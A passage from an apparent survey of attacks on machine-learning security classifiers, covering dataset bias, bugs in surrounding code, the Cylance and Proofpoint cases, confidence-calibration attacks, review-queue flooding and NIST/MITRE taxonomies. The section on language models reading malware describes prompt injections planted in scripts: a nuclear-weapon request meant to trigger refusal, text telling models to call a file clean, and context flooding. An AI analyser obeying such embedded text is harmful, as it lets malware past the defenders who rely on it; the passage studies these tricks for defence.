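| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10%, fully |

The other three mistakes are inaccurate labels, tuning the model on test data, and failing to compare it with a simple alternative.

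In one experiment, Arp and colleagues measured how sampling bias affects Android malware detectors. About 80% of the apps in a widely used collection came from Google Play, but 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus products flagged came from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this will probably collect benign apps from one source and malware from another.

Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones, first from Chinese stores and then from Google Play. When the malware came from Chinese stores, the web address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs that an app was benign. When all the apps came from Google Play, the share of malware that Drebin missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because benign apps outnumbered malware by ten to one.

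Comparing a detector with a simple alternative can also reveal that a test is too easy. Kitsune is a network intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count is unusually high or low. On recorded traffic from the spread of the Mirai malware, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%. The attack had caused an obvious change in traffic, and all benign activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues suggest only that this recording does not justify such a complex detector, not that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network.

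Tests of VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects flawed code, gave a similar result. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, a linear classifier with one-eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3% of the flawed code, while the network found 81.8%. The linear classifier used only runs of three words or symbols, regardless of where they occurred. The network had probably also learned telltale combinations rather than how the code worked.

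Excluding difficult cases is a less obvious way to inflate a result. Arp and colleagues write that researchers must not remove examples with uncertain labels from the test data. Kan and colleagues removed apps from theirs when antivirus products disagreed about them.

Claims about robustness can suffer from the same kind of error. If researchers test a defence only with attacks designed for other models, the attacks may fail because they do not suit the defence, making the classifier look safer than it is. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend testing with adaptive attacks that use full knowledge of the model where possible. They consider this mandatory in security research, but more than half of the papers they reviewed fell at least partly short.

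The survey team chose the 30 papers as representative instead of sampling them at random, and the papers are now at least six years old. Of the 135 original researchers the team asked about its findings, 49 replied, and they agreed 63% of the time on average. All 49 accepted that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so the true rates of these mistakes may be higher. The survey does not measure how often developers of commercial products make the same mistakes, because they seldom publish their tests in enough detail to check.

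### Bugs in the code around the model

Even a well-trained classifier can give wrong answers if the software that runs it has a bug. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues searched for such bugs in open-source software around the start of 2016. They found three in the image-analysis library OpenCV and two in Malheur, which groups malware by its behaviour in a sandbox. They also found one in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to open compressed files. Attackers could exploit six of the seven bugs. Three received entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

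To find bugs that cause misclassification, Stevens and colleagues adapted fuzzing, a form of automatic testing that runs a program on many altered inputs and checks for crashes. A wrong classification doesn't normally cause a crash, so they modified the software to crash whenever its answer changed from right to wrong. Starting from a picture of a face, the tool produced an image that a person would still clearly see as a face, but OpenCV detected no face in it. The fault was in the code that turned the image file into a picture, so the face detector didn't receive the picture a person would see.

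Some of these bugs give an attacker more power than an ordinary adversarial input, which affects only its own features. A memory-corruption bug may let one malicious file overwrite the features of every file in the batch, including those from honest users. In Malheur, this could put malware into the wrong groups and delay its analysis. Such failures can be hard to notice because the program keeps running and producing answers.

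Faulty arithmetic can also cause a wrong decision. An invalid calculation may produce NaN ("not a number"), a special value that then spreads through later steps. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN never counts as greater than or equal to a threshold. A product that blocks files only when the score reaches the threshold would let such a file through, even though the classifier produced no valid score for it.

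These bugs need the same testing and patching as other software. Neither more training data nor a monotone design would fix them. By late January 2016, maintainers had patched two of the vulnerabilities that Stevens and colleagues reported, and OpenCV's maintainers had promised to address the three in their library in later releases.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber said it had found an easy way to bypass the antivirus product of Cylance, a BlackBerry-owned company known for using machine learning. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers noticed that the product seemed to give special treatment to files from a certain video game. They added strings from the game to 384 known malicious files, and more than 83% then passed as benign.

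CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US group that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that the bypass worked about 85% of the time for the researchers. In Cylance's own tests, it worked half the time. The advisory concludes that an attacker would need little effort or skill, because the bypass only added text without changing the malware itself.

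This is the same kind of failure as when good words get spam past a filter. According to the advisory, it happened because the system, which combined several models, relied too heavily on particular details. The system also used unusual design choices to let certain known programs through, presumably to reduce false alarms. But anyone can copy a string out of a game, so finding one in a file is poor evidence that the file belongs to the game.

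BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but disputed Skylight's description of it as a universal bypass. It said the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company fixed its cloud-based scoring by 21 July, three days after the announcement, and said an update for customers' computers would follow within days. SecurityWeek reports that Skylight published without giving the company a chance to prepare a patch, although Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse.

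To fix the problem, Cylance changed the software that reads files so that it would detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance called the flaw fully remediated. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the known strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on experience with neural networks in other fields and wrote that it knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder. By then, Suciu and colleagues had published successful attacks on a neural network that reads Windows programs, so the center's doubt was better founded than its advisory suggests.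 Neither side reported testing the patched product against different strings.

### Proofpoint's exposed scores

Proofpoint's Email Protection, a product that filters email for businesses, exposed its classifier's scores by writing them into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) states that an attacker who collected these scores could build a copy of the classifier, called a surrogate model, using the scored messages as training examples, and learn from it how to write messages that receive better scores.

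The scores were meant to show customers how the filter had rated their mail. But some customers' mail systems returned undeliverable messages with the scores still attached, so outsiders could see them. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) advises customers to reject mail for invalid recipients earlier, so that it is not returned with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which the company says would not make the product less effective.

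Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the affected engine filters spam and is not used to detect malware. The exposed score was also an interim one that the product did not use directly to block messages. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine whose scoring changed in real time and differed for each recipient.

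A surrogate can be useful without matching the final score, so the fact that the score was interim is a weak defence. Frequent updates are a stronger one, because a copy of an old model gradually becomes less useful. The speed of that decline depends on how much each update changes the model, which Proofpoint does not specify. The vulnerability record gives no success rate for the attack, so it is unclear from public evidence how serious the exposure was. Removing the scores would have had few drawbacks, though it would not have stopped attackers who learn from labels alone.

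### Language models that read malware

Security companies now also use large language models to examine suspicious code. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes Project Ire, an agent that analyses a program function by function and decides without human help whether it is malicious. Such a system may give its verdict in words, with no numerical threshold for an attacker to get under. Its design instead assumes that the model can keep the analyst's instructions separate from the text of the file.

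*GuardBreaker* (2026), a report from the Slovak security company ESET, explains why this assumption is unsafe. The model receives instructions and file contents together, and current models cannot reliably separate them. An attacker can therefore influence the model by putting text in a file, a technique called prompt injection.

ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. One comment in the script contained a request for help with a nuclear weapon. A computer ignores comments when it runs a script, but a language model reads them. ESET believes that the attackers wanted the model to refuse the request, as models normally do, and stop before it reached the malicious code.

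ESET is interpreting the attackers' motive and has not reported that the comment stopped any scanner. It is unclear whether the target used a scanner that a refusal would have affected. The interpretation is reasonable because the comment has no effect when the script runs, and the group's other recent malware checked for conventional analysis tools.

Others tried this before UAC-0099. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes Python packages from June 2026 that contained text about biological and nuclear weapons for the same apparent purpose. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an assessment that this could work in weak systems, which give the model the beginning of a file without marking it as untrusted. The model might refuse, become confused, or reach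 a verdict before it gets to the malware. ESET also mentions a package that told models to report it as clean, and another that used a huge amount of repeated text to fill a model's context window.

The best measurements come from *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which covers 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All contained text aimed at AI analysis tools. The most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. GuardBreaker is not one of the four families, so this figure does not show how well its comment would work. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection* reports that another sample tried to get itself classed as benign and failed.

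Even an unreliable trick can be worth using if it takes almost no effort. Fetterman found the same two-line comment, which claims that a script is harmless and needs no analysis, in nine other scripts from at least four separate sources.

A refusal to classify a file helps the attacker if the surrounding software blocks only files that the model labels "malicious", because the file is then allowed as if it had been labeled "benign". The software can instead allow a file only when the model has processed all of it and labeled it "benign". The two rules give different results only when the model fails to process the whole file or to return a label.

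| Result of the analysis | Block only if malicious | Allow only if benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Blocked | Blocked |
| Benign, after a complete reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refusal | Allowed | Held for another check |
| No answer, or only part of the file read | Allowed | Held for another check |
| Invalid score, such as NaN | Allowed | Held for another check |

Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* proposes letting defenders temporarily switch off particular safeguards for authorised work. That would make refusals less common, but it would not stop a comment that calls the file harmless from misleading a model. The stricter rule in the table would not stop this either, and it requires another system or a person to examine every file it holds back. Fetterman's advice to treat any text inside a sample as evidence about the sample, and never as an instruction, addresses both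 refusals and misleading comments. A language model can act on such text only if it is readable, so a separate program can search for it and report apparent attempts at manipulation.

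## Attacks on confidence estimates and on human review

Holding doubtful files for another check helps only if the classifier's confidence shows which files are doubtful. An attacker can target that confidence directly, sometimes without changing any of the classifier's predicted labels.

### Calibration and its error measure

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration researchers measure confidence in the chosen label. For a detector with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.95 means 95% confidence in "malicious", and a score of 0.05 means 95% confidence in "benign".

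The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard estimate. It sorts N verdicts into M bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/N) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|

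Here n₁ is the number of verdicts in the first bin, and so on. Suppose a detector gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins:

| Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, and 87 verdicts are correct. An attacker then lowers the confidence of the first 80 verdicts to 0.55 without changing any label. Their gap grows to 0.35 and the ECE to 0.30, but 87 verdicts are still correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

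A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful for choosing what to review. If 1% of 10,000 files are malicious and a detector calls every file benign with 99% confidence, its ECE is zero and it misses all 100 malicious files. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) explain in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that deferral depends on ranking, meaning whether wrong verdicts get lower confidence than right ones. Rescaling the scores can correct their calibration without changing the ranking. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of prompt injection, also warns that a pooled error doesn't show which part of the score range is miscalibrated.

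### Two ways to harm a system that defers

A product might block files scoring at least 0.90, allow those below 0.30 and send the rest to an analyst. If an attacker lowers a malicious file's score from 0.95 to 0.70, the file goes to an analyst instead of being blocked. If the attacker lowers another malicious file's score from 0.40 to 0.10, the product allows it and no analyst sees it. The classifier already favoured the wrong label for the second file at 0.40, but its prediction looks certain only after the attack.

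*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes these as attacks on availability, which flood reviewers, and attacks on integrity, which keep doubtful inputs away from them. For malware in a two-class detector, both require lowering the malware score, so an attacker attempting ordinary evasion may cause either one in the process. Attackers can also flood reviewers without using malware, by submitting harmless files that look somewhat suspicious.

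Emde and colleagues also note that operators of critical systems may monitor a classifier's calibration and withdraw the classifier when calibration worsens. An attacker could therefore put it out of service indirectly, by worsening its calibration without causing any wrong labels.

### Calibration attacks on image classifiers

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested four forms of attack that must leave the predicted label unchanged. The results below are for a network that sorts small images into 100 classes. The attacker could query the network but did not know its weights.

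| Attack | What it does to confidence | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it for every answer | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it for every answer | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it for right answers and raises it for wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | Moves each answer towards a randomly chosen level | 0.558 | 0.514 |

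Accuracy was 88.1% throughout. Maximum miscalibration requires the attacker to know which answers are right. This is a strong assumption for images but not for malware, because malware authors know what their own files are.

The size of these errors partly reflects the number of classes. In the worst case, every right answer has the lowest confidence possible with K classes, 1/K, and every wrong answer has a confidence of 1. If q is the accuracy, then

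largest ECE = q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

The error is limited to 0.99 for this network but to 0.51 for a malware detector with two classes and 98% accuracy, because the detector's confidence in its chosen label cannot fall below one half. The image figures therefore don't apply directly to malware detectors, though an error of 0.51 would still make the confidence useless.

The ECE values in the table understate the harm of the overconfidence attack. On another image collection, where the network was 96.6% accurate, the attack raised average confidence from 0.936 to 0.992 but reduced the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028. The ECE stayed low because the network was nearly always right, so its average confidence was still close to its accuracy. But the network made the same mistakes as before, and few low-confidence answers remained for a person to check.

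Obadinma and colleagues found it easier to lower a classifier's confidence than to raise it. Starting from images classified with about 90% confidence, they needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. The sigmoid would produce a similar asymmetry in a two-class detector, because lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 takes a logit change of 0.8, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 takes a change of 2.4.

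These attacks were also harder to detect than attacks that change labels. One detector of adversarial inputs was 98.0% accurate against a black-box label-changing attack, but 65.5% accurate against the underconfidence attack and 50.5%, close to chance, against the overconfidence attack. The underconfidence attack transferred only partly between networks. Images altered to attack one network architecture raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of another from 0.051 to between 0.104 and 0.196, depending on the method.

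### What adversarial training does to confidence

Emde and colleagues attacked a network that classifies photographs, changing each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training. The table gives the calibration error in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the confidence in the true label | 47.23 | 11.62 |
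| Lower the confidence in the predicted label | 25.17 | 13.54 |

The paper's text highlights a rise from 3.70 to 47.23 with ordinary training and from 9.03 to 13.54 with adversarial training. These two results come from different attacks, and the training methods can be compared fairly only under the same attack. Adversarial training helped considerably against both attacks.

Adversarial training also made calibration worse on unaltered inputs. On a dataset of smaller images, the adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.69% on unaltered inputs, higher than the ordinary network's 18.79% under the strongest attack.

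Emde and colleagues also calculate how bad calibration could get under any sufficiently small change to the input. They start with a classifier for which they can prove that the label will not change and that each confidence will stay within known limits. They then search for the combination of confidences within those limits that gives the largest calibration error. The bound is approximate and covers only small changes to pixel values.

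Ledda and colleagues explain why adversarial training makes classifiers hesitant. Suppose the true probability that an input belongs to a class is z, and an attacker can shift the classifier's output by β. Training balances the loss from attacks in both directions. In an idealised two-class case, the best output is

α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the classifier learns to output 0.74. This lower confidence makes confident errors harder to produce, because an attacker must raise the output further to reach near-certainty. But a product that sends every verdict below 80% confidence to an analyst will send this one, even though 90% confidence was justified. Adversarial training can therefore lengthen the review queue even when nobody attacks, unless the operator resets the confidence thresholds.

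Tests on 23 adversarially trained image networks mostly fit this account. Ledda and colleagues used a signed calibration error that is positive when a network is underconfident, and it was positive for 21 of the networks before any attack. After an overconfidence attack, only nine of the 23 were overconfident on average. An underconfidence attack lowered the confidence of nearly all the networks, in one case raising the signed error from 0.09 to 0.22. One network appeared almost unaffected, but the researchers consider that result unreliable because the network's design interferes with gradient-based attacks.

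Unfamiliar inputs remained a problem. For six of the networks, the researchers measured how often the network assigned higher uncertainty to an image from an unknown class than to one from a known class. This happened 82% to 84% of the time before the attack. After the attacker made the unknown images look more certain, it happened 64% to 68% of the time in five networks and 35% of the time in the other, which therefore usually assigned lower uncertainty to the unknown images. New malware families pose a similar problem, though the percentages may differ.

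### Evidence from security data

All the experiments so far in this section used images, and most made tiny changes to many pixels. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends under- and overconfidence attacks to graph neural networks, which learn from connections between items. Most 2025 and 2026 work on security tasks examines related problems, such as natural drift or attacks that also change the label.

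The most detailed evidence concerns drift. Herzog and colleagues used the same Google Play apps as the MalSets study to compare sixteen combinations of malware classifier and confidence measure over 30 months. They measured the share of each month's errors that fell among the 400 apps with the lowest confidence. A random choice of 400 apps would have captured 11.7% of the errors on average. The sixteen combinations captured between 17.2% and 30.6%, so even the best missed more than two thirds of its errors.

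Some classifiers were least reliable when they were most confident. The classifier with the highest F1 score was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, which was higher than its overall error rate. If human reviewers were sent only low-confidence verdicts, they would never see those errors.

The researchers also simulated a product that set its limit each month from the previous six months' scores, aiming to refer 400 apps to analysts. For nine of the sixteen combinations, F1 was lower on the remaining apps than on all apps. F1 can fall because many of the referred apps are correctly detected malware, and removing a correct detection lowers F1 while removing a correctly allowed app leaves it unchanged. One classifier had an F1 of 0.391 on all apps. On the apps it kept, its F1 was 0.258 with one confidence measure and 0.432 with another, although its labels were identical in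 both cases.

These figures mean that analysts would have spent much of their time confirming correct detections while other malware passed unseen. Deferral did not necessarily reduce detection overall, since analysts could still recognise the malware sent to them. The workload was also hard to control, with average referral rates ranging from 8.9% to 23.6% of apps against the target of 11.7%. These problems arose without any attack on the confidence measure.

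Attacks can also break the formal guarantee of conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The method uses ordinary data to set the cut-off for including a label. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows why the guarantee fails for altered network traffic. An attacker who lowers the probability of the true label makes that label miss the cut-off more often, and in the extreme case the set almost never contains it.

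*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports calibration errors of about 0.24 and 0.25 for detectors of AI-generated images under two attacks. In one test, the share of generated images that passed as real rose from 1.0% to 35.6%. Some of the calibration error reflects lost accuracy, because the attacks also changed the predicted labels.

Language models have a related weakness when they state their confidence in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that a method designed to improve calibration did so but was more vulnerable to attack. Some intrusion detectors now use language models, and *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes confident errors as common in them. The paper proposes adding a layer that either labels an alert or defers it to an analyst.

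### Altered pages in a real review queue

The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues is one of the few to show what reaches analysts in practice. The detector combined several image classifiers for tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The study covered pages imitating the 40 websites phishers targeted most.

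Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages and judged whether each could be an adversarial example. They had planned to stop after finding 100 possible examples, which took 4,600 pages. At that rate of about 2.2%, the month's full queue would contain roughly 200 if the unexamined half was similar.

The other 4,500 pages were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or a changing background. Far more pages were in the queue for ordinary reasons like these than because of attacks.

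Attackers used simple tricks to alter the pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and masked part of the page on three. Some pages combined several changes. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. The team has published screenshots of all 100 pages so that others can check its judgements.

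The study shows that real phishing pages with crude alterations can make a commercial detector uncertain. It can't show how often such alterations succeed, because the queue excluded altered pages that the detector confidently blocked or confidently allowed. The attackers may not have intended to create uncertainty, and some of the 100 pages may be failed attempts to get a confident "benign" classification.

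The sample is also weak evidence of how common gradient-based attacks are. A successful one might make the classifier confidently wrong, which would keep the page out of the queue, and a person looking at a screenshot could overlook changes of one or two colour steps. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain how attackers made the pages. Their view that attackers would prefer low-effort methods that work is still reasonable and fits what they found.

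### How a small rise fills a queue

The 9,174 uncertain pages in July average 296 a day. If each page takes three minutes to check and an analyst spends six hours a day checking, one analyst can check 120 pages a day. Three analysts can check 360, which is 64 more than the daily average.

Suppose also that the detector examined 300,000 pages that month, so that it marked 3.1% as uncertain. If that share rises by one percentage point, the queue receives 3,000 more pages, or about 393 a day in total. The workload has grown by a third, and the analysts fall behind by 33 pages each day:

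backlog after t days = (arrivals per day − pages checked per day) × t

By the end of the month, about 1,000 pages are waiting for review, which is nearly three days' work for the whole team. During that delay, the product either lets users open phishing pages or blocks legitimate ones, depending on how it treats pages under review.

Using up the analysts' spare capacity would take 64 extra uncertain pages a day. The sample suggests that about six a day were adversarial in July 2022, so attackers would have had to add about ten times that number. That seems achievable for anyone who can generate pages automatically, but the study contains no evidence that anyone was trying.

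An overloaded operator may narrow the review band. If the product then allows pages in the less suspicious part of the original band, some malicious pages that an analyst would have caught will get through. Flooding can thus lead to evasion even if the attacker never pushes a page's score below the original limit.

### When deferral is worth the exposure

Deferral let a person review the 100 altered phishing pages, which the product would otherwise have had to block or allow on weak evidence. The earlier results for *Quantifiable Uncertainty*'s malware detector also support deferral, since the detector missed less malware when it referred more cases.

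The case for deferral is much weaker when an attack produces a confident error. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* argues that altered malware can resemble few of a classifier's training examples and still be labelled benign with over 99% confidence. A human-review band based on that score would let the file through. A separate measure of how unfamiliar an input is would therefore be worth using, although the image experiments with unknown classes show that attackers can sometimes manipulate that too.

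Operators can detect flooding because the review queue grows, and they can then add staff or investigate. Confident misses don't add to the queue. Checking a random sample of allowed inputs would eventually reveal them, but slowly when they are rare. If one allowed page in 10,000 is malicious, an analyst who checks 50 a day will find one about every 200 days.

Deferring borderline cases to analysts therefore seems worthwhile if they have spare time and the product doesn't automatically allow the cases they can't get to. Deferral can't be relied on to stop inputs that the classifier labels benign with high confidence.

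## How the weaknesses are classified and how they differ between security tasks

The published classifications differ mainly in what they classify. Academic researchers and NIST classify attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps one catalogue of what attackers do and another of flaws in products. Each classification therefore gives a different, incomplete description of the same incident.

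### Attacks by influence, violation and specificity

The oldest of these schemes dates from 2006, before deep learning became common. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) presents a later version and shows how the class of an attack affects the costs to the attacker and the defender. The scheme classifies attacks by three properties.

- Influence: a causative attack changes what the classifier learns by interfering with its training data, while an exploratory attack leaves the training alone.
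- Violation: an integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless. Later versions add privacy, for attacks that extract information about the system's users.
- Specificity: this is a sliding scale, from attacks aimed at one particular input to attacks where any success will do.

The scheme classifies poisoning as causative and evasion as exploratory. Adding good words to a spam message and making tiny gradient-guided changes to a file are both exploratory integrity attacks. The scheme is easy to apply because it needs little information about the attack, but for the same reason it can't distinguish between two evasions that need different defences.

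### NIST's taxonomy and its draft successor

Vassilev and colleagues published NIST's current taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. They separate predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI, and sort attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They give each class a code. Evasion, an integrity violation that happens after deployment, is NISTAML.022, and evasion by an attacker who can only query the model is NISTAML.025.

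The list of capabilities is the most useful addition to the older scheme. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, or may submit queries and see the answers. The list also includes a restriction for poisoning attacks in which the attacker can't choose the labels. Evasion requires control of the inputs, which a spammer or malware author has by default, while poisoning requires access that a defender may be able to remove.

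The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical side of a system. Vassilev and colleagues leave out ordinary inaccuracy, so the intrusion detector that failed on new Heartbleed traffic falls outside it. They also leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies, which would cover many of the bugs in file-reading code described earlier. These exclusions keep the taxonomy manageable, but attackers can still exploit the weaknesses it leaves out. For example, an attacker can evade detection by using a learned shortcut that previously caused only ordinary errors.

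Attacks on confidence also fit poorly into NIST's classification. Papernot and colleagues listed confidence reduction as a separate goal, but NIST has no such class. NIST defines an availability attack as deliberate interference that keeps others from getting timely and reliable access to a service, and flooding analysts with uncertain inputs seems to meet that definition. However, the availability attacks NIST lists for predictive AI are poisoning attacks and attacks that increase a model's energy use or response time. Recording a flooded review queue as "evasion" would misstate the attacker's goal, because the attacker may not have wanted any wrong labels.

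On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released an initial public draft of a successor, SP 2400-102. Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so its contents may still change. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions through other software, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It keeps the 2025 edition's sorting properties but replaces the term "AI" with "SI", short for super intelligence.

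NIST has not announced any change to how it classifies evasion, and the draft by Vassilev and colleagues still lists evasion among its keywords. The March 2025 codes are the ones to use for a conventional malware detector or spam filter until NIST finishes the new edition.

The new focus continues a trend. According to Cisco, which helped write the 2025 edition, the edition before it focused on predictive AI. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI. Agentic attacks are relevant to security companies, since products such as Microsoft's Project Ire are themselves agents. But most of the evidence on classifier evasion is about predictive systems, which are no longer the main subject of the series.

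### MITRE's two catalogues

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It records tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given step), techniques (how the attacker tries to achieve it) and case studies. Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia traces it to a threat matrix that MITRE and Microsoft released in 2020 with partners including IBM and Nvidia. The catalogue took its present name in 2021.

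The technique closest to evasion in MITRE ATLAS is *Evade AI Model* (AML.T0015). It covers data altered so that a model fails to identify the contents correctly, for instance to get past malware detection or network scanning, and deepfakes that defeat biometric sign-in. Unlike NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS treats evasion as one step in a longer operation, after which the attacker still has to steal or damage something.

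ATLAS draws on observed attacks, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, so its cases are not necessarily crimes. Besides the Cylance and Proofpoint cases described earlier, it includes two by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, researchers evaded a deep-learning detector for traffic between malware and its operators. In the other, they evaded a detector for the domain names that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, generate automatically. Vassilev and colleagues note that all four were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to real-world attacks.

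MITRE's other catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, describes mistakes in products. Its relevant entry, *CWE-1039*, dates from 2018 and covers products that use machine learning to recognise something but don't properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead the model. The entry lists automated cyber defence among the technologies it applies to. Treating the problem as a weakness in the product, rather than as an outsider's attack, means the developer can be asked to fix it.

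The entry is less clear about what the developer did wrong. It attributes the weakness to inadequate training data and a lack of testing and evaluation, and elsewhere to choices made during optimisation. It also says developers may have failed to check inputs before the model received them. All of these can contribute, but the emphasis on too little training data doesn't fit the evidence well. Suciu and colleagues found that the MalConv model trained on 12.5 million programs was the easiest of their three to evade with gradient-guided additions.

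MITRE acknowledges that CWE-1039 is too coarse. It is a "class", a very abstract kind of entry, with no more specific "base" entries beneath it. MITRE suggests that this may reflect "a lack of classification-oriented weakness research", and tells users to look for the original mistake before falling back on CWE-1039.

Existing research already describes several weaknesses that could become more specific entries. One is a final layer that lets benign evidence cancel malicious evidence, and another is software that allows a file whenever the model returns no verdict. Developers could test for either. By contrast, "inadequate handling of adversarial inputs" applies to almost every classifier that anyone has attacked successfully.

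### The Cylance bypass under each scheme

The Cylance case is a good test of the classification schemes because the attack, the vendor's response and the fix are all public. Researchers added strings from a video game to known malware, and Cylance's product classified many of the modified files as benign.

| Scheme | Classification | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity, largely indiscriminate | The attack left the model unchanged and worked on many files | The researchers' method and the cause |
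| NIST AI 100-2 | Predictive AI, deployment stage, integrity, control of inputs, partial knowledge | What an attacker needs in order to repeat it | Why borrowed strings lowered the score |
| ATLAS | Evade AI Model, with a case study | What the researchers did | Which design choices made it possible |
| CWE-1039 | Inadequate handling of adversarial inputs | The product had a flaw for the vendor to fix | Which part of the product to change |

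Some of these classifications depend on judgement. The researchers did not have the training data, but they had noticed that the product treated files from one game differently, so "gray-box" describes their knowledge better than "black-box". Vassilev and colleagues also call the case a universal evasion attack. In research on images, a change is called universal if it works on most inputs. The researchers' success rate fits that definition better than the rate Cylance measured.

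None of the schemes records the cause that mattered for the repair, which was that the product relied heavily on a few features anyone could copy. An engineer who knew only that the case was classified as NISTAML.022 or CWE-1039 could not have worked out which features to remove.

Malware that carries a message for a language model shows the same problem. MITRE gives prompt injection as an example of CWE-1039, so the Ukrainian script with a comment about nuclear weapons gets the same number as the Cylance strings. NIST separates the two by placing indirect prompt injection under generative AI. It also distinguishes injections that attack availability, such as by provoking a refusal, from those that attack integrity, such as by getting the model to call a file clean. NIST's division is better here because a repair for one weakness would not fix the other. The Cylance strings outweighed evidence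 inside a classifier, while the comment exploited a model's inability to separate instructions from data.

A complete incident record therefore needs at least two of the published labels, one for the attack and one for the weakness, and a plain description of the cause. The schemes are still useful for counting and for shared vocabulary, but they are of little use for predicting what will go wrong in a particular product.

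### Seven tasks compared

NIST's taxonomy is deliberately independent of the type of data. An altered email and a person in a mask can both count as evasion, although the two attackers face very different constraints. However, Vassilev and colleagues say that adversarial inputs in cybersecurity must respect constraints imposed by the application and how it represents data. Those constraints vary widely between tasks.

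Most of the evidence about files, apps and network traffic comes from researchers, who usually worked with a copy of the detector or a substitute. For phishing pages and face verification, some of the best evidence comes from real fraud attempts. Much of the evidence on face verification comes from ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies.

| Task | What the adversary controls | What must stay intact | Assumption that tends to fail | Best evidence |
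|---|---|---|---|---|
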